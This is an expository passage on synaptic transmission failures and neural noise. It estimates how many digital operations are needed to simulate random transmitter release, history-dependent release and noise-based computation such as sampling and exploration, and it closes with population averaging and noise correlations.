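Many spikes that arrive at a cortical neuron's synapses trigger no transmitter release, which causes some of the variation in the neuron's input. The reference tally of 1e14 synaptic events per second includes these failures. The number of operations in a digital model can be a fifth of this tally or about fifty times as large, depending on what the model has to reproduce about the failures.

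### The binomial model of release

A synapse has one or more release sites, and an arriving spike makes each site release either one vesicle or none. The binomial model assumes that the sites act independently. It has three parameters: the number of sites N, the probability p that a site releases its vesicle, and the effect q of one vesicle on the receiving neuron's voltage. For each arriving spike,

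mean effect = N × p × q

variance = N × p × (1 − p) × q²

CV = √((1 − p) / (N × p)).

The mean effect of a spike is the synaptic weight. Suppose a synapse has one site, with p = 0.2 and q = 0.5 mV. On average, four spikes out of five have no effect and the fifth shifts the voltage by 0.5 mV, so the weight is 0.1 mV. The standard deviation is 0.2 mV, so the CV is 2. With five sites and each vesicle having a fifth of the effect, the weight would be the same, but the CV would fall to 0.89 and only about a third of spikes would fail completely.

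The effect of a vesicle, q, also varies, but this adds little to the synapse's variability. If q has a CV of 0.3, the CV of the one-site synapse rises only from 2 to 2.11.

Maass and Zador (1999) note in *Dynamic Stochastic Synapses as Computational Units* that many hippocampal synapses have a single release site, while a pair of connected cortical neurons typically has several. The examples below use one site, so p is also the synapse's release probability.

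### Measured release probabilities

The most direct way to measure p is to count successes at one synapse. *Release probability increases towards distal dendrites boosting high-frequency signal transfer* reports such counts from slices of rat hippocampus, where a calcium-sensitive dye flashed in a single spine when transmission succeeded. Each count covered only 14 to 30 trials, so the estimates are imprecise. If p is 0.2, the standard error after 20 trials is 0.09, so a measured value of 0.1 or 0.3 would not be surprising.

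Another method uses the model's equations. Changing the calcium concentration around the cells changes p but should leave N and q alone, in which case

variance = q × mean − mean² / N.

This is a parabola. Its initial slope gives q, its curvature gives N, and p then follows from the mean. *Optogenetic stimulation reveals distinct modulatory properties of thalamostriatal vs corticostriatal glutamatergic inputs* applied the method to interneurons in the striatum, deep in the brain, and found a release probability of 0.74 for inputs from the thalamus and 0.51 for inputs from the cortex. For hippocampal synapses, *Astrocytes Optimize the Synaptic Transmission of Information* uses 0.2, an average reported in earlier work.

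Published release probabilities run from below 0.1 to above 0.9, so no single average describes all synapses. *Molecular Machines Regulating the Release Probability of Synaptic Vesicles* (Körber and Kuner, 2016) reports that release probability differs between types of synapse, between synapses on the same axon, and between groups of vesicles in one axon terminal.

Release probabilities measured in slices are probably too high for a living brain. Experimenters usually keep slices in fluid with at least 2 millimolar (mM) calcium, whereas *A calcium-based plasticity model for predicting long-term potentiation and depression* gives 1 to 1.3 mM for the living brain and corrects its release probabilities accordingly. In the striatal experiments, lowering calcium from 2 to 1 mM weakened responses from both kinds of input. A release probability of 0.2 is therefore reasonable for worked examples,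 but the true average could well be lower.

### Three ways to count

At a release probability of 0.2, the reference figure of 1e14 arriving spikes per second implies 2e13 releases per second. An estimator can count all the arrivals, count only the releases, or replace each random event with its average.

Counting arrivals makes sense if the model has to reproduce the randomness of transmission, because the program must then decide at each arrival whether the synapse releases transmitter. This takes 1e14 decisions per second, plus an addition for each of the 2e13 releases.

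Counting only releases gives 2e13 additions, because a failed transmission leaves the receiving neuron's voltage unchanged. This count assumes that determining which transmissions succeed takes no operations. Random molecular motion determines this in a synapse, but a program has to compute it.

The averaging method adds the synaptic weight, 0.1 mV in the example, each time a spike arrives. It takes 1e14 additions and no random numbers. It assumes that the receiving neuron would work equally well without the random fluctuations in transmitter release, which can be large. A neuron with 10,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second gets 200 spikes within a 20 ms membrane time constant. On average, 40 of them release transmitter, with a standard deviation of 5.7, or 14% of the mean. The average neuron in the reference tally gets about 23 spikes in that time, so the standard deviation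 is 41% of the mean.

### What the random choices cost

A simple random-number generator turns one 64-bit number into the next with three shifts and three exclusive-or operations, which compare two numbers bit by bit. A comparison to decide whether the synapse releases brings the total to seven operations per arrival. Simulating failures literally therefore takes about seven times as many operations as adding the average.

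Programs can avoid most of these draws. When an axon fires, its spike reaches a long list of synapses, and the program can draw the number of failures before the next success:

failures to skip = ln(U) / ln(1 − p), rounded down,

where U is a random number between 0 and 1. If U is 0.3 and p is 0.2, the formula gives 5.4, so the program skips five synapses and the sixth releases transmitter. This takes one random number per release instead of one per arrival. The logarithm is expensive, however, and the synapses in the list must share the same p or fall into groups that do.

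Deciding for 64 synapses at once takes even fewer operations per synapse. In a random 64-bit number, each bit is 1 with probability 1/2. Combining two such numbers with a bitwise "or" raises the probability to 3/4. A bitwise "and" with a third random number halves it to 3/8, and another "and" with a fourth halves it again to 3/16, or 0.19. Generating the four random numbers and combining them takes 27 operations in all, and decides whether each of 64 arrivals causes a release, with a probability close to 0.2.

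The table assumes that a logarithm takes ten operations, the same as Izhikevich's figure for an exponential.

| Method | Operations per arriving spike | Reference tally, operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Releases only, with free selection | 0.2 | 2e13 |
| Random release, 64 synapses at once | 0.6 | 6e13 |
| Average effect at every arrival | 1 | 1e14 |
| Random release, skipping failures | 4 | 4e14 |
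| Random release, one draw per arrival | 7.2 | 7e14 |

Simulating random release can thus take fewer operations than adding the average. But this depends on the unit, because the 27 operations act on 64-bit numbers. The 64-synapse method takes about 29 bit-operations per arrival, while adding an 8-bit average takes 8.

### One synapse as a communication channel

Failures also limit how much a synapse can tell the receiving neuron. Suppose that in each short time window the axon either fires or doesn't, and that the synapse can lose a spike but never invents one. Real synapses do occasionally release a vesicle without a spike, so this is a slightly favourable case. The channel capacity, the largest average amount of information that one use of the channel can transmit, is

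capacity = log2(1 + p × (1 − p)^((1 − p)/p)).

A reliable synapse has a capacity of 1 bit. With p = 0.5 the formula gives log2(1.25) = 0.32 bits, and with p = 0.2 it gives log2(1.082) = 0.11 bits. Losing four-fifths of the spikes therefore reduces capacity by almost nine-tenths, because silence at the receiver is no longer reliable evidence that the axon didn't fire.

To reach this capacity at p = 0.2, the axon would have to fire in 38% of windows, far more often than real neurons do. If an axon fires at random an average of once per second, and windows are 3 ms long, a reliable synapse transmits 9.8 bits per spike and a synapse with p = 0.2 transmits 1.7 bits per arriving spike. The 1.7 figure is higher than 0.11 because a rare spike is more informative when it gets through.

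Zador (1998), in *Impact of synaptic unreliability on the information transmitted by spiking neurons*, argues that synapses are the main bottleneck for information in cortical circuits. Transmission at excitatory synapses can fail, and the effect of a vesicle varies, so these synapses are much less reliable than the mechanism that generates spikes. The single-synapse calculation is consistent with this, but a neuron's output depends on all its synapses together, which is the case Zador set out to analyse.

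Manwani and Koch (2001), in *Detecting and Estimating Signals over Noisy and Unreliable Synapses*, found that a small number of parallel synapses significantly increases information capacity. In the simple channel above, two synapses from the same axon, each with p = 0.2, raise the capacity from 0.11 to 0.22 bits, and five raise it to 0.48, because a spike is lost only if every synapse fails.

### How a precise weight can use unreliable events

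Bartol and colleagues derived 4.7 bits from the matching sizes of paired synapses, a figure that seems to conflict with the low capacity of a single event. The two synapses in a pair fail independently, so their release histories differ, and their sizes can match only if each synapse averages over many spikes.

Bartol and colleagues calculated how many. Out of n arriving spikes, an average of n × p cause a release, with a variance of n × p × (1 − p). Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives

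CV = √((1 − p) / (n × p)),

and solving for n gives

n = (1 − p) / (p × CV²).

For p = 0.2 and the published CV of 0.083, n is 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.0069), or 581 spikes. At 1 Hz, this takes almost ten minutes. A synapse with p = 0.1 needs 1,306 spikes, or about 22 minutes, and one with p = 0.5 needs 145, or about two and a half minutes.

These times are sensitive to the assumed precision and firing rate. If the true scatter is 17%, as the typical difference between partners suggests, 132 spikes are enough at p = 0.2, and they take about two minutes at 1 Hz. At 0.1 Hz, the 581 spikes would take more than an hour and a half. Bartol and colleagues treat their figures as lower limits because synapses have other sources of variability. They suggest that the averaging happens through CaMKII, an enzyme involved in learning, which integrates calcium signals over minutes to hours.

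The averaging explains how activity can set a weight precisely, but a single spike carries very little information about that weight. Suppose a synapse's release probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. Finding out which takes 1 bit, but one arriving spike gives the receiving neuron only about 0.05 bits. Release probability is a large part of a synapse's weight, at least in the hippocampus. *Vesicular release probability sets the strength of individual Schaffer collateral synapses* identifies it as the main determinant of a synapse's strength there.

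A release site acts on a weight much as stochastic rounding acts on a stored number. It turns 0.1 mV into either 0 or 0.5 mV, with an average of 0.1 mV. If a simulator reproduces the failures, each event has only two outcomes, but the simulator still has to store the release probability precisely enough to get the average right.

### The energy explanation

The most common explanation for unreliable synapses is that releases use a lot of energy. Lennie's budget assumes that half of arriving spikes fail to cause a release. If every spike caused one, the receiving cells would use twice as much energy and the total energy per spike would rise by a little over 50%, so the cortex could sustain only about 0.11 spikes per second per neuron instead of 0.16.

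Levy and Baxter (2002), in *Energy-Efficient Neuronal Computation via Quantal Synaptic Failures*, argue that random failures optimize one form of information processing relative to the energy it uses. A rough calculation makes this plausible. With reliable synapses, the average neuron's 1,160 incoming spikes per second could deliver up to 11,400 bits, at 9.8 bits each. With a release probability of p = 0.2, they would still deliver about 2,000 bits. The neuron's own spikes, at 1 Hz and the same time resolution, can carry at most about 10 bits per second. Most of the input information can't reach the output anyway, so failures might save four-fifths of the energy used for release while losing little that the neuron could pass on. But the calculation assumes independent inputs and doesn't show that the information the neuron needs would survive.

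The case is weaker for a single synapse. In the 3 ms example, a reliable synapse transmits 9.8 bits per release and one with p = 0.2 transmits 8.5, so failures slightly reduce efficiency. *Enhancement of information transmission efficiency by synaptic failures* (2004) shows that information per release can rise with the failure probability, but this must depend on the pattern of spikes, since it doesn't happen for the independent spikes in the example. Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham (2020), in *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*, similarly conclude that noise from variable transmission increases total information only under restricted conditions, and information per release under broader ones.

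The result also depends on which side of the synapse has its energy use counted. Lu and colleagues found that synapses with a high release probability are more efficient. *Effects of Metabolic Energy on Synaptic Transmission and Dendritic Integration* objects that they counted only the energy used by the axon terminal, although the receiving side uses far more. Counting both sides favours a low release probability.

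Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, extend Levy's earlier analysis to the whole cortex and divide the energy budget by function. Balasubramanian (2021) explains in *Brain power* that communication here means moving information without transforming it, while computation means that a neuron estimates some hidden quantity from its inputs and encodes the result in the intervals between its spikes. Levy and Calvert's measure of bits per joule peaks when the number of a neuron's input synapses times their success rate is about 2,000, close to their estimate from data. This match supports the theory but constrains only the product, so 10,000 synapses with a success rate of 0.2 fit as well as 4,000 with a success rate of 0.5.

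Such energy audits are sensitive to their assumptions. An earlier version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), estimated that communication uses just over 20 times as much energy as computation, rather than 35 times.

The experiments described here support the general principle more than the specific claim about failures, because they changed the size of the synaptic response and not the release probability. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes earlier work on the connection from the retina to the thalamus, which found that a larger synaptic current would transmit more information but the natural current transmits the most per unit of energy. *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* reports the same pattern for a connection from the thalamus to the visual cortex.

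Another objection is that a synapse's efficiency means little apart from the task its network performs. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* (Schug, Benzing and Steger, 2021) therefore simulated whole networks that learn a task. Random release with adjustable probabilities still improved energy efficiency, and the networks spent most of their energy on a small set of important synapses.

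If failures serve only to save energy, a digital model can leave them out and add the average effect instead. It would then use 1e14 additions, while the brain uses 2e13 releases.

### When failure depends on history

So far, every spike has had the same chance of causing a release. In real synapses this chance changes from spike to spike, which neuroscientists call short-term plasticity. Calcium left over from recent spikes can raise it (facilitation), while the loss of ready vesicles lowers it (depression). Maass and Zador's model combines the two:

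p = 1 − e^(−C × V)

C represents facilitation, which jumps after every arriving spike and then decays to its resting value. V represents the supply of vesicles, which drops only when a spike causes a release, then recovers. The release probability therefore depends on when earlier spikes arrived and whether they caused a release.

With one set of parameters from Maass and Zador, C starts at 1.5 and V at 0.5, so the first spike has a release probability of 0.53. Suppose a second spike arrives five of the model's time units later. If the first spike caused a release, V is still zero and the second spike cannot cause one. If the first spike failed, C has risen to 1.76 and the second spike causes a release with probability 0.58. The second spike's average release probability is 0.28, which is wrong in both cases. A program that drew the two outcomes independently, using the average probabilities,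 would produce two releases in 15% of pairs, but the model never produces two at this interval.

A fixed average also misses computations that synapses perform. Maass and Zador consider a neuron that has to detect whether any of its input neurons fires at least twice within a time window. The neuron can do this easily if its synapses almost always fail on the first spike and release on the second. Maass and Zador prove that no spiking neuron with fixed weights can do it. Roughly speaking, such a neuron can't distinguish well enough between two spikes on one axon and single spikes on two axons.

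In the second example, a simple threshold gate receives two batches of n bits and must detect whether any bit changed from 0 to 1. One gate can do this if each input that was 1 in the first batch has its weight set to zero for the second. A feedforward circuit with fixed weights needs at least n/log(n + 1) gates, or about 100 for 1,000 inputs if the logarithm is base 2. An ordinary program needs only a couple of logic steps per input, so the result shows a limit of networks with fixed weights and doesn't imply that digital computers in general need many operations for this task.

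Simulating the full release model still takes a lot of computation. Each arriving spike requires three exponentials (for the decay of C, the recovery of V and the release probability), a random draw, and some multiplications and additions. At ten operations per exponential, this comes to about 50 operations per event, or 5e15 per second for the reference tally. The program must also store C and V for every synapse, which adds 200 terabytes at 8 bits each. Looking up the exponentials in a table would reduce the arithmetic considerably.

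Low firing rates make much of this work unnecessary. Maass and Zador put the time scales of facilitation and depression at a few hundred milliseconds to hours or longer. An effect with a time constant of 300 ms decays to 4% after one second, so at an average rate of 0.1 to 1 Hz, the fast processes have returned to rest before most isolated spikes arrive. For those spikes, a program can use a fixed release probability. It needs the full calculation when spikes come in bursts. It also has to track the slower processes separately, but it can update them much less often.

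## Whether neural noise does computational work

A digital model can leave out release failures and voltage fluctuations unless the brain uses them to compute, in which case the model must either include them or get the same result another way. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain uses them, and the answer may differ between circuits.

### Noise as the price of cheap parts

Some parts of the nervous system are very reliable. Haefner, Savin and colleagues (2024), in *How does the brain compute with probabilities?*, note that the early auditory system works out the direction of a sound with enormous, extremely reliable synapses, and that spike counts in the retina vary about as little as they can. In the cortex, by contrast, the variance of a neuron's spike count across repeats of a stimulus is roughly equal to its mean. Carlsmith cites a textbook observation that synapses where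 failures would do harm have many release sites. So the cortex could probably be more reliable than it is, and the obvious explanation is that greater reliability would take more energy.

A synapse can become more reliable without changing its weight, but only by using more energy. If a synapse has one release site and a release probability p of 0.2, halving the standard deviation of its effect requires quadrupling the odds of release, p/(1 − p). This raises p to 0.5, and each vesicle's effect must shrink to keep the weight the same. The odds grow with the fourth power of the calcium concentration in the axon terminal, so this takes 41% more calcium, and the pumps that remove it use 41% more energy. The synapse could instead release four times as many vesicles, each with a quarter of the transmitter, but that requires more membrane, more transport, and more of the actin filaments that hold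 vesicles in place.

| What uses the energy | Cost, for standard deviation σ | Cost of halving σ |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping out calcium | σ^(−1/2) | 1.4 times as much |
| Vesicle membrane | σ^(−2/3) | 1.6 times |
| Actin filaments | σ^(−4/3) | 2.5 times |
| Transporting vesicles | σ^(−2) | 4 times |

Researchers built these costs into small artificial networks that learned to classify handwritten digits. The networks had two hidden layers of 100 units, and each synapse's effect varied randomly around an adjustable mean, with an adjustable standard deviation. Training minimized the classification error plus a penalty for large weights and one of the four reliability costs. As the researchers increased the reliability cost, the synapses became noisier and accuracy fell. At any given level of that cost, accuracy was considerably better if each synapse could have its own noise level than if all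 had the same one. Training made the synapses precise where a small error in the weight would reduce accuracy most, and left the others noisy.

Nobody can directly measure how important a synapse is to a living brain, but the model also makes two testable predictions. Synapses that receive more spikes should be less variable, and less variable synapses should learn more slowly. Existing recordings from the visual cortex agree with both. In one set, variability fell as the input neuron's firing rate rose. In another, synapses with a higher release probability strengthened less after stimulation meant to strengthen them. These recordings support the predicted direction of the effects but can't confirm their size, because nobody knows how many resources a real synapse uses to be reliable. The second prediction also depends on the training method, which automatically slows learning at important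 synapses.

*Synaptic plasticity as Bayesian inference* (2014) proposes a rival theory that makes the same predictions. In this theory, a synapse's variability matches the uncertainty about what its weight should be.

A synapse that receives many spikes also gets a lot of feedback about the right weight, so its weight should be more certain and less variable. The theory that synapses track uncertainty and the theory that they merely save energy are mathematically related, because a penalty on reliability closely resembles a term in a standard method of approximate Bayesian inference. The recordings therefore can't show which theory is right.

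If neural noise is explained entirely by energy savings, a digital model can add average effects and skip the random draws. The results from the trained networks support this, since more noise meant lower accuracy.

### Noise that helps a weak signal over a threshold

In stochastic resonance, added noise makes a weak signal easier to detect. Suppose a neuron's threshold is 20 mV above rest, and its input is either 15 or 18 mV. Without noise it never fires, so its output is the same for both inputs. The table shows how often the voltage exceeds the threshold with different amounts of Gaussian noise.

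| Standard deviation of the noise | Input of 15 mV | Input of 18 mV |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mV | almost never | 0.003% of readings |
| 3 mV | 5% | 25% |
| 20 mV | 40% | 46% |

With 3 mV of noise, 100 independent readings contain about 5 spikes for the weaker input and 25 for the stronger one, a difference that is easy to detect. With 20 mV, the counts are about 40 and 46, and chance alone often produces a difference of that size. The signal is therefore clearest at an intermediate noise level.

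In 1993, Douglass and colleagues demonstrated the effect in touch-sensitive cells of crayfish by adding noise to a weak stimulus. Their experiment showed that a neuron can benefit from noise, but not that brains adjust their own noise to get that benefit.

A digital system can do without the noise here by lowering the threshold to 16.5 mV, which distinguishes the two inputs correctly from a single reading, or by passing on the voltage itself. Noise helps only because the threshold is too high and the neuron's output has just two levels. Dither and stochastic rounding help a simulator in a similar way.

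A model that copied the noise anyway would need a random number for each neuron at each step. With 86 billion neurons, 1 ms steps and six operations per random number, that is about 5e14 operations per second, five times the reference tally. Splitting each 64-bit random number into eight 8-bit ones would bring the number of operations needed to generate them below the tally.

### Activity as samples from a distribution

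A more ambitious proposal, the sampling hypothesis, gives noise a central role in perception. An image often has several possible interpretations. For example, a dark shape in fog might be a person with probability 0.7 and a tree with probability 0.3. These probabilities, given the image, form the posterior distribution. Under this hypothesis, neural activity represents the distribution by moving at random between interpretations, spending 70% of the time on the person and 30% on the tree.

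Buesing, Bill and colleagues (2011), in *Neural Dynamics as Sampling*, proved that networks of noisy spiking neurons can do this. In their model, each neuron represents a variable that is either on or off, and a spike turns it on for a fixed time τ. The neuron's voltage, in suitable units, has to equal the log-odds of its variable, given the current state of all the others:

voltage = ln(P(on) / P(off))

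For a family called Boltzmann distributions, this voltage is a constant plus the weights of the synapses from neurons that are currently on, so a simple model neuron can compute it. If the neuron isn't already on, its chance of firing in each time step is

1 / (1 + τ × e^(−voltage)),

with τ measured in steps.

Suppose τ is 20 ms, the steps are 1 ms, and the variable should be on with probability 0.1. The voltage is ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.2, and the chance of firing is 1 in 181 per step. The neuron fires about five times per second, and each spike turns the variable on for 20 ms, so it is on for 100 ms of every second, or 10% of the time. If a neuron with a synaptic weight of 2.2 then turns on, the voltage rises to 0 and the odds of the variable being on become even.

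Buesing and colleagues proved that the network visits each pattern of activity with the right probability. If some neurons are held at observed values, the others sample from the distribution given those observations. Pecevski, Buesing and Maass (2011), in *Probabilistic Inference in General Graphical Models through Sampling in Stochastic Networks*, extended the approach to more complex distributions and described variability between trials as a necessary ingredient of the computation. Networks that compute in this way do need that variability, but the proofs don't establish whether the cortex is one of them.

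### Evidence from the visual cortex

Orbán, Berkes and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*, tested the hypothesis on the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process images. Their model treats an image patch as a sum of simple features, such as edges, multiplied by an overall contrast, and it treats the voltages of V1 neurons as samples of how strongly each feature is present. A faint image leaves the feature strengths uncertain, so voltages should vary more at low contrast. Rotating a pattern of stripes changes which neurons respond most but doesn't make the image more ambiguous, so it should have little effect on the variability.

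Recordings from cats and monkeys agreed with both predictions. The agreement is more convincing because most of the model's parameters came from the statistics of natural images, and Orbán and colleagues tuned only three to neural data. Festa, Aschner and colleagues also found support for the hypothesis in recordings from macaque V1 (*Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics*, 2021).

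The hypothesis also predicts that if the brain's prior expectations are accurate, spontaneous activity should have the same distribution as the activity that natural scenes evoke. A blank screen provides no evidence about features, so the samples should reflect the prior, and an accurate prior matches the average of the posteriors over many natural scenes. Berkes and colleagues reported evidence for this in 2011. In ferret V1, spontaneous activity was more similar to activity during natural movies than to activity during stripes or random blocks. Haefner and colleagues add that the similarity increased as the animals developed, but they also cite work that complicates this account.

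Haefner and colleagues include supporters of several competing theories, two of which hold that firing rates represent the distribution and variability is just noise. The researchers argue that correlated fluctuations between neurons, which supporters of sampling often cite, don't favour any of the theories. The brain's estimate changes between trials, for example because of small eye movements, and this produces similar correlations whatever the code. A failed prediction doesn't rule out a theory either, because the assumed model of how images arise may be wrong. The ferret data are more useful because one of the rival codes predicts that average firing rates should match, but doesn't in general predict that entire distributions should.

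Variability could also carry information without consisting of samples. In *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability*, Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2020) propose that neurons' average response represents a stimulus feature, while variability in their gain, the factor that scales their responses, represents uncertainty about that feature. They found that gain variability in two visual areas of the macaque changed with the uncertainty of the stimulus.

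*Sampling-based probabilistic inference emerges from learning in neural circuits* (2018) poses the most serious difficulty for the sampling hypothesis. Networks that learned under a penalty on reliability developed responses resembling posterior samples, although nobody had built in a sampling algorithm. According to the paper, the same responses would appear even if later stages used only the average and ignored the variability. Evidence that V1 activity looks like sampling therefore doesn't by itself show that the brain uses it for sampling.

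### What a sample costs

Sampling is slow if the answer has to be precise. If an event has probability p, its frequency in n independent samples has a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) / n).

The standard error is largest at p = 0.5, where reducing it to one percentage point takes 2,500 samples. At p = 0.1, 900 are enough. Orbán and colleagues treat voltages about 20 ms apart as independent samples, so one set of neurons would need 50 seconds to collect 2,500. In half a second it would collect 25, which gives a standard error of 10 percentage points at p = 0.5.

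A limited number of samples may be enough for many decisions, and Orbán and colleagues cite evidence that it can account for human performance in a range of tasks. *Fast sampling for Bayesian inference in neural circuits* (2014) argues that sampling is practical only if independent samples follow each other quickly compared with the time available for behaviour, and looks for network dynamics that achieve this. *Ensembles of Spiking Neurons with Noise Support Optimal Probabilistic Inference* (Legenstein and Maass, 2014) instead represents each variable with a group of neurons, which provides many samples at once.

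A digital system can sometimes calculate a probability exactly instead of estimating it from samples. In the single-neuron example, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−voltage)), which takes about 12 operations to calculate if an exponential counts as ten. Estimating it from 2,500 samples takes about 20,000 operations, because each sample requires eight to generate a random number, compare it and count the result.

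Sampling becomes more efficient than exact calculation when many variables depend on each other. An exact calculation may have to add up about a million combinations for 20 on-or-off variables, and about 1e30 for 100 variables, which is too many to compute. Sampling takes roughly 110 operations per variable per pass, so 2,500 passes through 100 variables take about 3e7 operations. Successive passes are usually correlated, so the real number is higher. For some problems, Buesing and colleagues describe deterministic methods that use the problem's structure to reorder the sums and products and avoid most of the work of exact calculation.

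A digital system might well use sampling too, but it could use pseudo-random numbers, which a fixed formula generates. The proof for spiking networks depends only on the probabilities of firing, not on what causes the randomness. Simulating such a network directly takes about 20 operations per neuron per step, including the exponential. With 1 ms steps, 86 billion neurons would require 1.7e15 operations per second, compared with 3.4e14 for integrate-and-fire neurons without noise.

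### Noise as a way to explore

An animal learning a skill by trial and error has to vary what it does to find something better. The clearest evidence that a particular brain circuit produces this variation comes from songbirds. Young zebra finches babble before they learn a stable song. In 2005, Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee temporarily silenced a forebrain area called LMAN in young finches, and the birds' songs immediately became much less variable. The birds could still sing, so the variation wasn't simply an unavoidable result of unreliable neurons.

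Tumer and Brainard showed in 2007 that even the small variations in an adult bird's song are useful for learning. A computer measured the pitch of one syllable as each Bengalese finch sang and played a burst of noise if, for example, the pitch was too low. The birds gradually shifted their pitch to avoid the bursts.

Variation lets the bird discover which pitches avoid the noise. Suppose its pitch averages 2,000 Hz with a standard deviation of 20 Hz, and the computer plays noise over every rendition below 2,000 Hz. Half the renditions escape the noise, and their average pitch is 2,016 Hz. If each success moves the bird's target a tenth of the way towards the pitch it has just sung, the target initially rises by an average of 1.6 Hz per success. If the bird instead sang exactly 1,999 Hz every time, it would always hear the noise and have no way to tell whether to sing higher or lower.

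A digital learner also needs to explore if it can't calculate the effect of its actions in advance. Pseudo-random variation works just as well as the bird's noise, so the learner doesn't have to copy that noise, and it could even try alternatives in a fixed order. It must record each variation so that it can reinforce the successful ones. If it has a mathematical model of how its actions affect the result, it can calculate the best direction of change and needs no random variation for that step.

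Simulating exploration takes little computation if it is confined to a circuit like the bird's. A million neurons that each draw 100 random numbers per second need about 6e8 operations per second, less than a hundred-thousandth of the reference tally. Exploration takes much more computation if it comes from release failures at every synapse. The model would then have to compute whether each arriving spike causes a release, which takes up to 7e14 operations per second by the simplest method, and also track which releases led to success.

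### Is the randomness simple?

Carlsmith guesses that reproducing the useful part of synaptic randomness wouldn't require many extra FLOP/s. The number of vesicles that a synapse releases seems to follow a binomial distribution, and Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to the project, thought that a program could sample from an approximation of it with little computation. Carlsmith also has the impression that noise is easy to add to an information-processing system and hard to limit. He suspects that limited resources explain much of synapses' unreliability, and notes that many neural network models leave the randomness out.

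The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter was less sure when Carlsmith interviewed him a year before publishing these estimates. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter, September 17, 2019*, he considered it an open question whether a simple distribution adequately describes the randomness or the brain manipulates it in more complex ways. He said that only about 20% of spikes trigger release and that nobody had fully explained why, and he saw no proof that the reason is energy efficiency. He also thought that many common simplifications in brain models reflect habit more than solid science. If so, the fact that most network models omit random release is only weak evidence that it is unimportant.

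Carlsmith is probably right that each random draw takes at most a few operations. De Schutter's concern is what determines the probabilities. If a synapse's release probability depends on its recent history, calculating it takes about 50 operations per event. Other influences, such as chemical signals from neighbouring cells, would add to this. Carlsmith's higher estimate of 100 FLOP per synaptic event, meant partly to allow for more complex control of release, would cover the history-dependent model, but nobody knows whether the remaining 50 FLOP would cover the other influences. Using this estimate raises the reference tally's total from 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP/s.

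### Experiments that could separate the views

More recordings of neural variability are unlikely to settle the dispute, because the energy and sampling theories predict similar patterns. A better test would change the variability of a group of sensory neurons while keeping their average activity the same, and then measure the animal's confidence in its decisions. If later stages of processing treat variability as uncertainty, the animal should become less confident when the neurons vary more, even in trials where the group's average is accurate. Confidence should depend only on the average if that is all the later stages use. This experiment would require precise control over many neurons at once.

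A similar experiment could test what release failures do. Researchers would raise the release probability of a set of synapses and reduce the effect of each vesicle to keep the synaptic weights the same. If failures only save energy, the animal should perform a familiar task at least as well as before, while its synapses use more energy. If failures help the animal explore, it should still perform familiar tasks well but learn new ones more slowly. If failures help neurons sample possible interpretations, the animal's judgments should become overconfident, because the neurons would switch between interpretations less often than the evidence warrants.

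## Averaging over many noisy neurons

A single reading of one neuron may carry only a bit or two of information, but many neurons respond to the same things. If a thousand neurons represent one quantity, such as the angle of an edge, and their noise is independent, their average activity is much more precise than the activity of any one of them. A digital model could store the angle once, as one precise number, and skip the arithmetic for a thousand noisy versions of it. This suggests reducing the reference tally of 1e14 synaptic events per second. The size of the reduction depends on how much averaging lowers the noise and on whether the neurons represent only one quantity.

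### What averaging gains

Suppose N neurons carry the same signal, each with independent noise of variance σ². The variances of independent noises add, so the sum has a noise variance of Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves σ²/N. The signal stays the same, so the SNR rises N-fold. If the SNR of one neuron is already well above 1, the gain is about

0.5 × log2(N) bits.

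Averaging over a thousand neurons gains 5.0 bits compared with one neuron, and each further bit requires four times as many neurons. The gain is smaller if single neurons are very noisy. With an SNR of 0.1, one neuron carries 0.07 bits and a thousand carry 3.3 bits.

In practice, the noise is partly shared. The noise correlation r measures how far two neurons' random fluctuations rise and fall together, from 0 for independent noise to 1 for identical noise. If every pair has the same r, the sum contains N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of rσ², and the average has a noise variance of

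σ² × (1 + (N − 1) × r) / N.

This is as if the group contained only

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent neurons.

| Noise correlation r | Effective number for N = 1,000 | Bits gained | Largest effective number for any N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5.0 | no limit |
| 0.01 | 91 | 3.3 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 1.7 | 10 |

Even weak correlations have a large effect, because the number of pairs grows with the square of N. The group's effective number of neurons stays below 1/r, no matter how many neurons it has.

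Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, used this kind of argument to explain why single neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys often detect small changes in a stimulus as well as a trained observer does, although an observer who averaged over many neurons should do far better. They recorded pairs of neurons during repeated stimuli and found an average correlation of 0.12. By the formula above, a pool of any size would be worth at most 8.3 independent neurons, a gain of 1.5 bits.

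### Which correlations limit the information

The formula is too pessimistic for neurons that respond differently to the stimulus. If one neuron's activity rises with the stimulus and another's falls, subtracting one from the other preserves the signal and cancels the shared noise. Half the difference has a noise variance of σ²(1 − r)/2, so a positive correlation reduces the noise. Even a neuron that does not respond to the stimulus can be useful. If its noise has the same variance as a responsive neuron's and a correlation of 0.5 with it, subtracting half its activity from the responsive neuron's raises the SNR by a third. Azeredo da Silveira and Berry (2014) calculate in *High-Fidelity Coding with Correlated Neurons* that positive correlations can reduce errors by many orders of magnitude in groups of a few tens of neurons. This theoretical result depends on the correlations having a favourable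 pattern.

Moreno-Bote, Beck and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, identified the pattern that does the damage. It consists of fluctuations that change the activity of the whole population exactly as a change in the stimulus would. Suppose noise in the eye makes an edge at 45° look like one at 46°, and every cortical neuron responds as it would to 46°. No later stage can detect the mistake, however many neurons it averages over. The variance of the best estimate is then the sum of two parts:

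error variance = (private variance / N) + shared variance.

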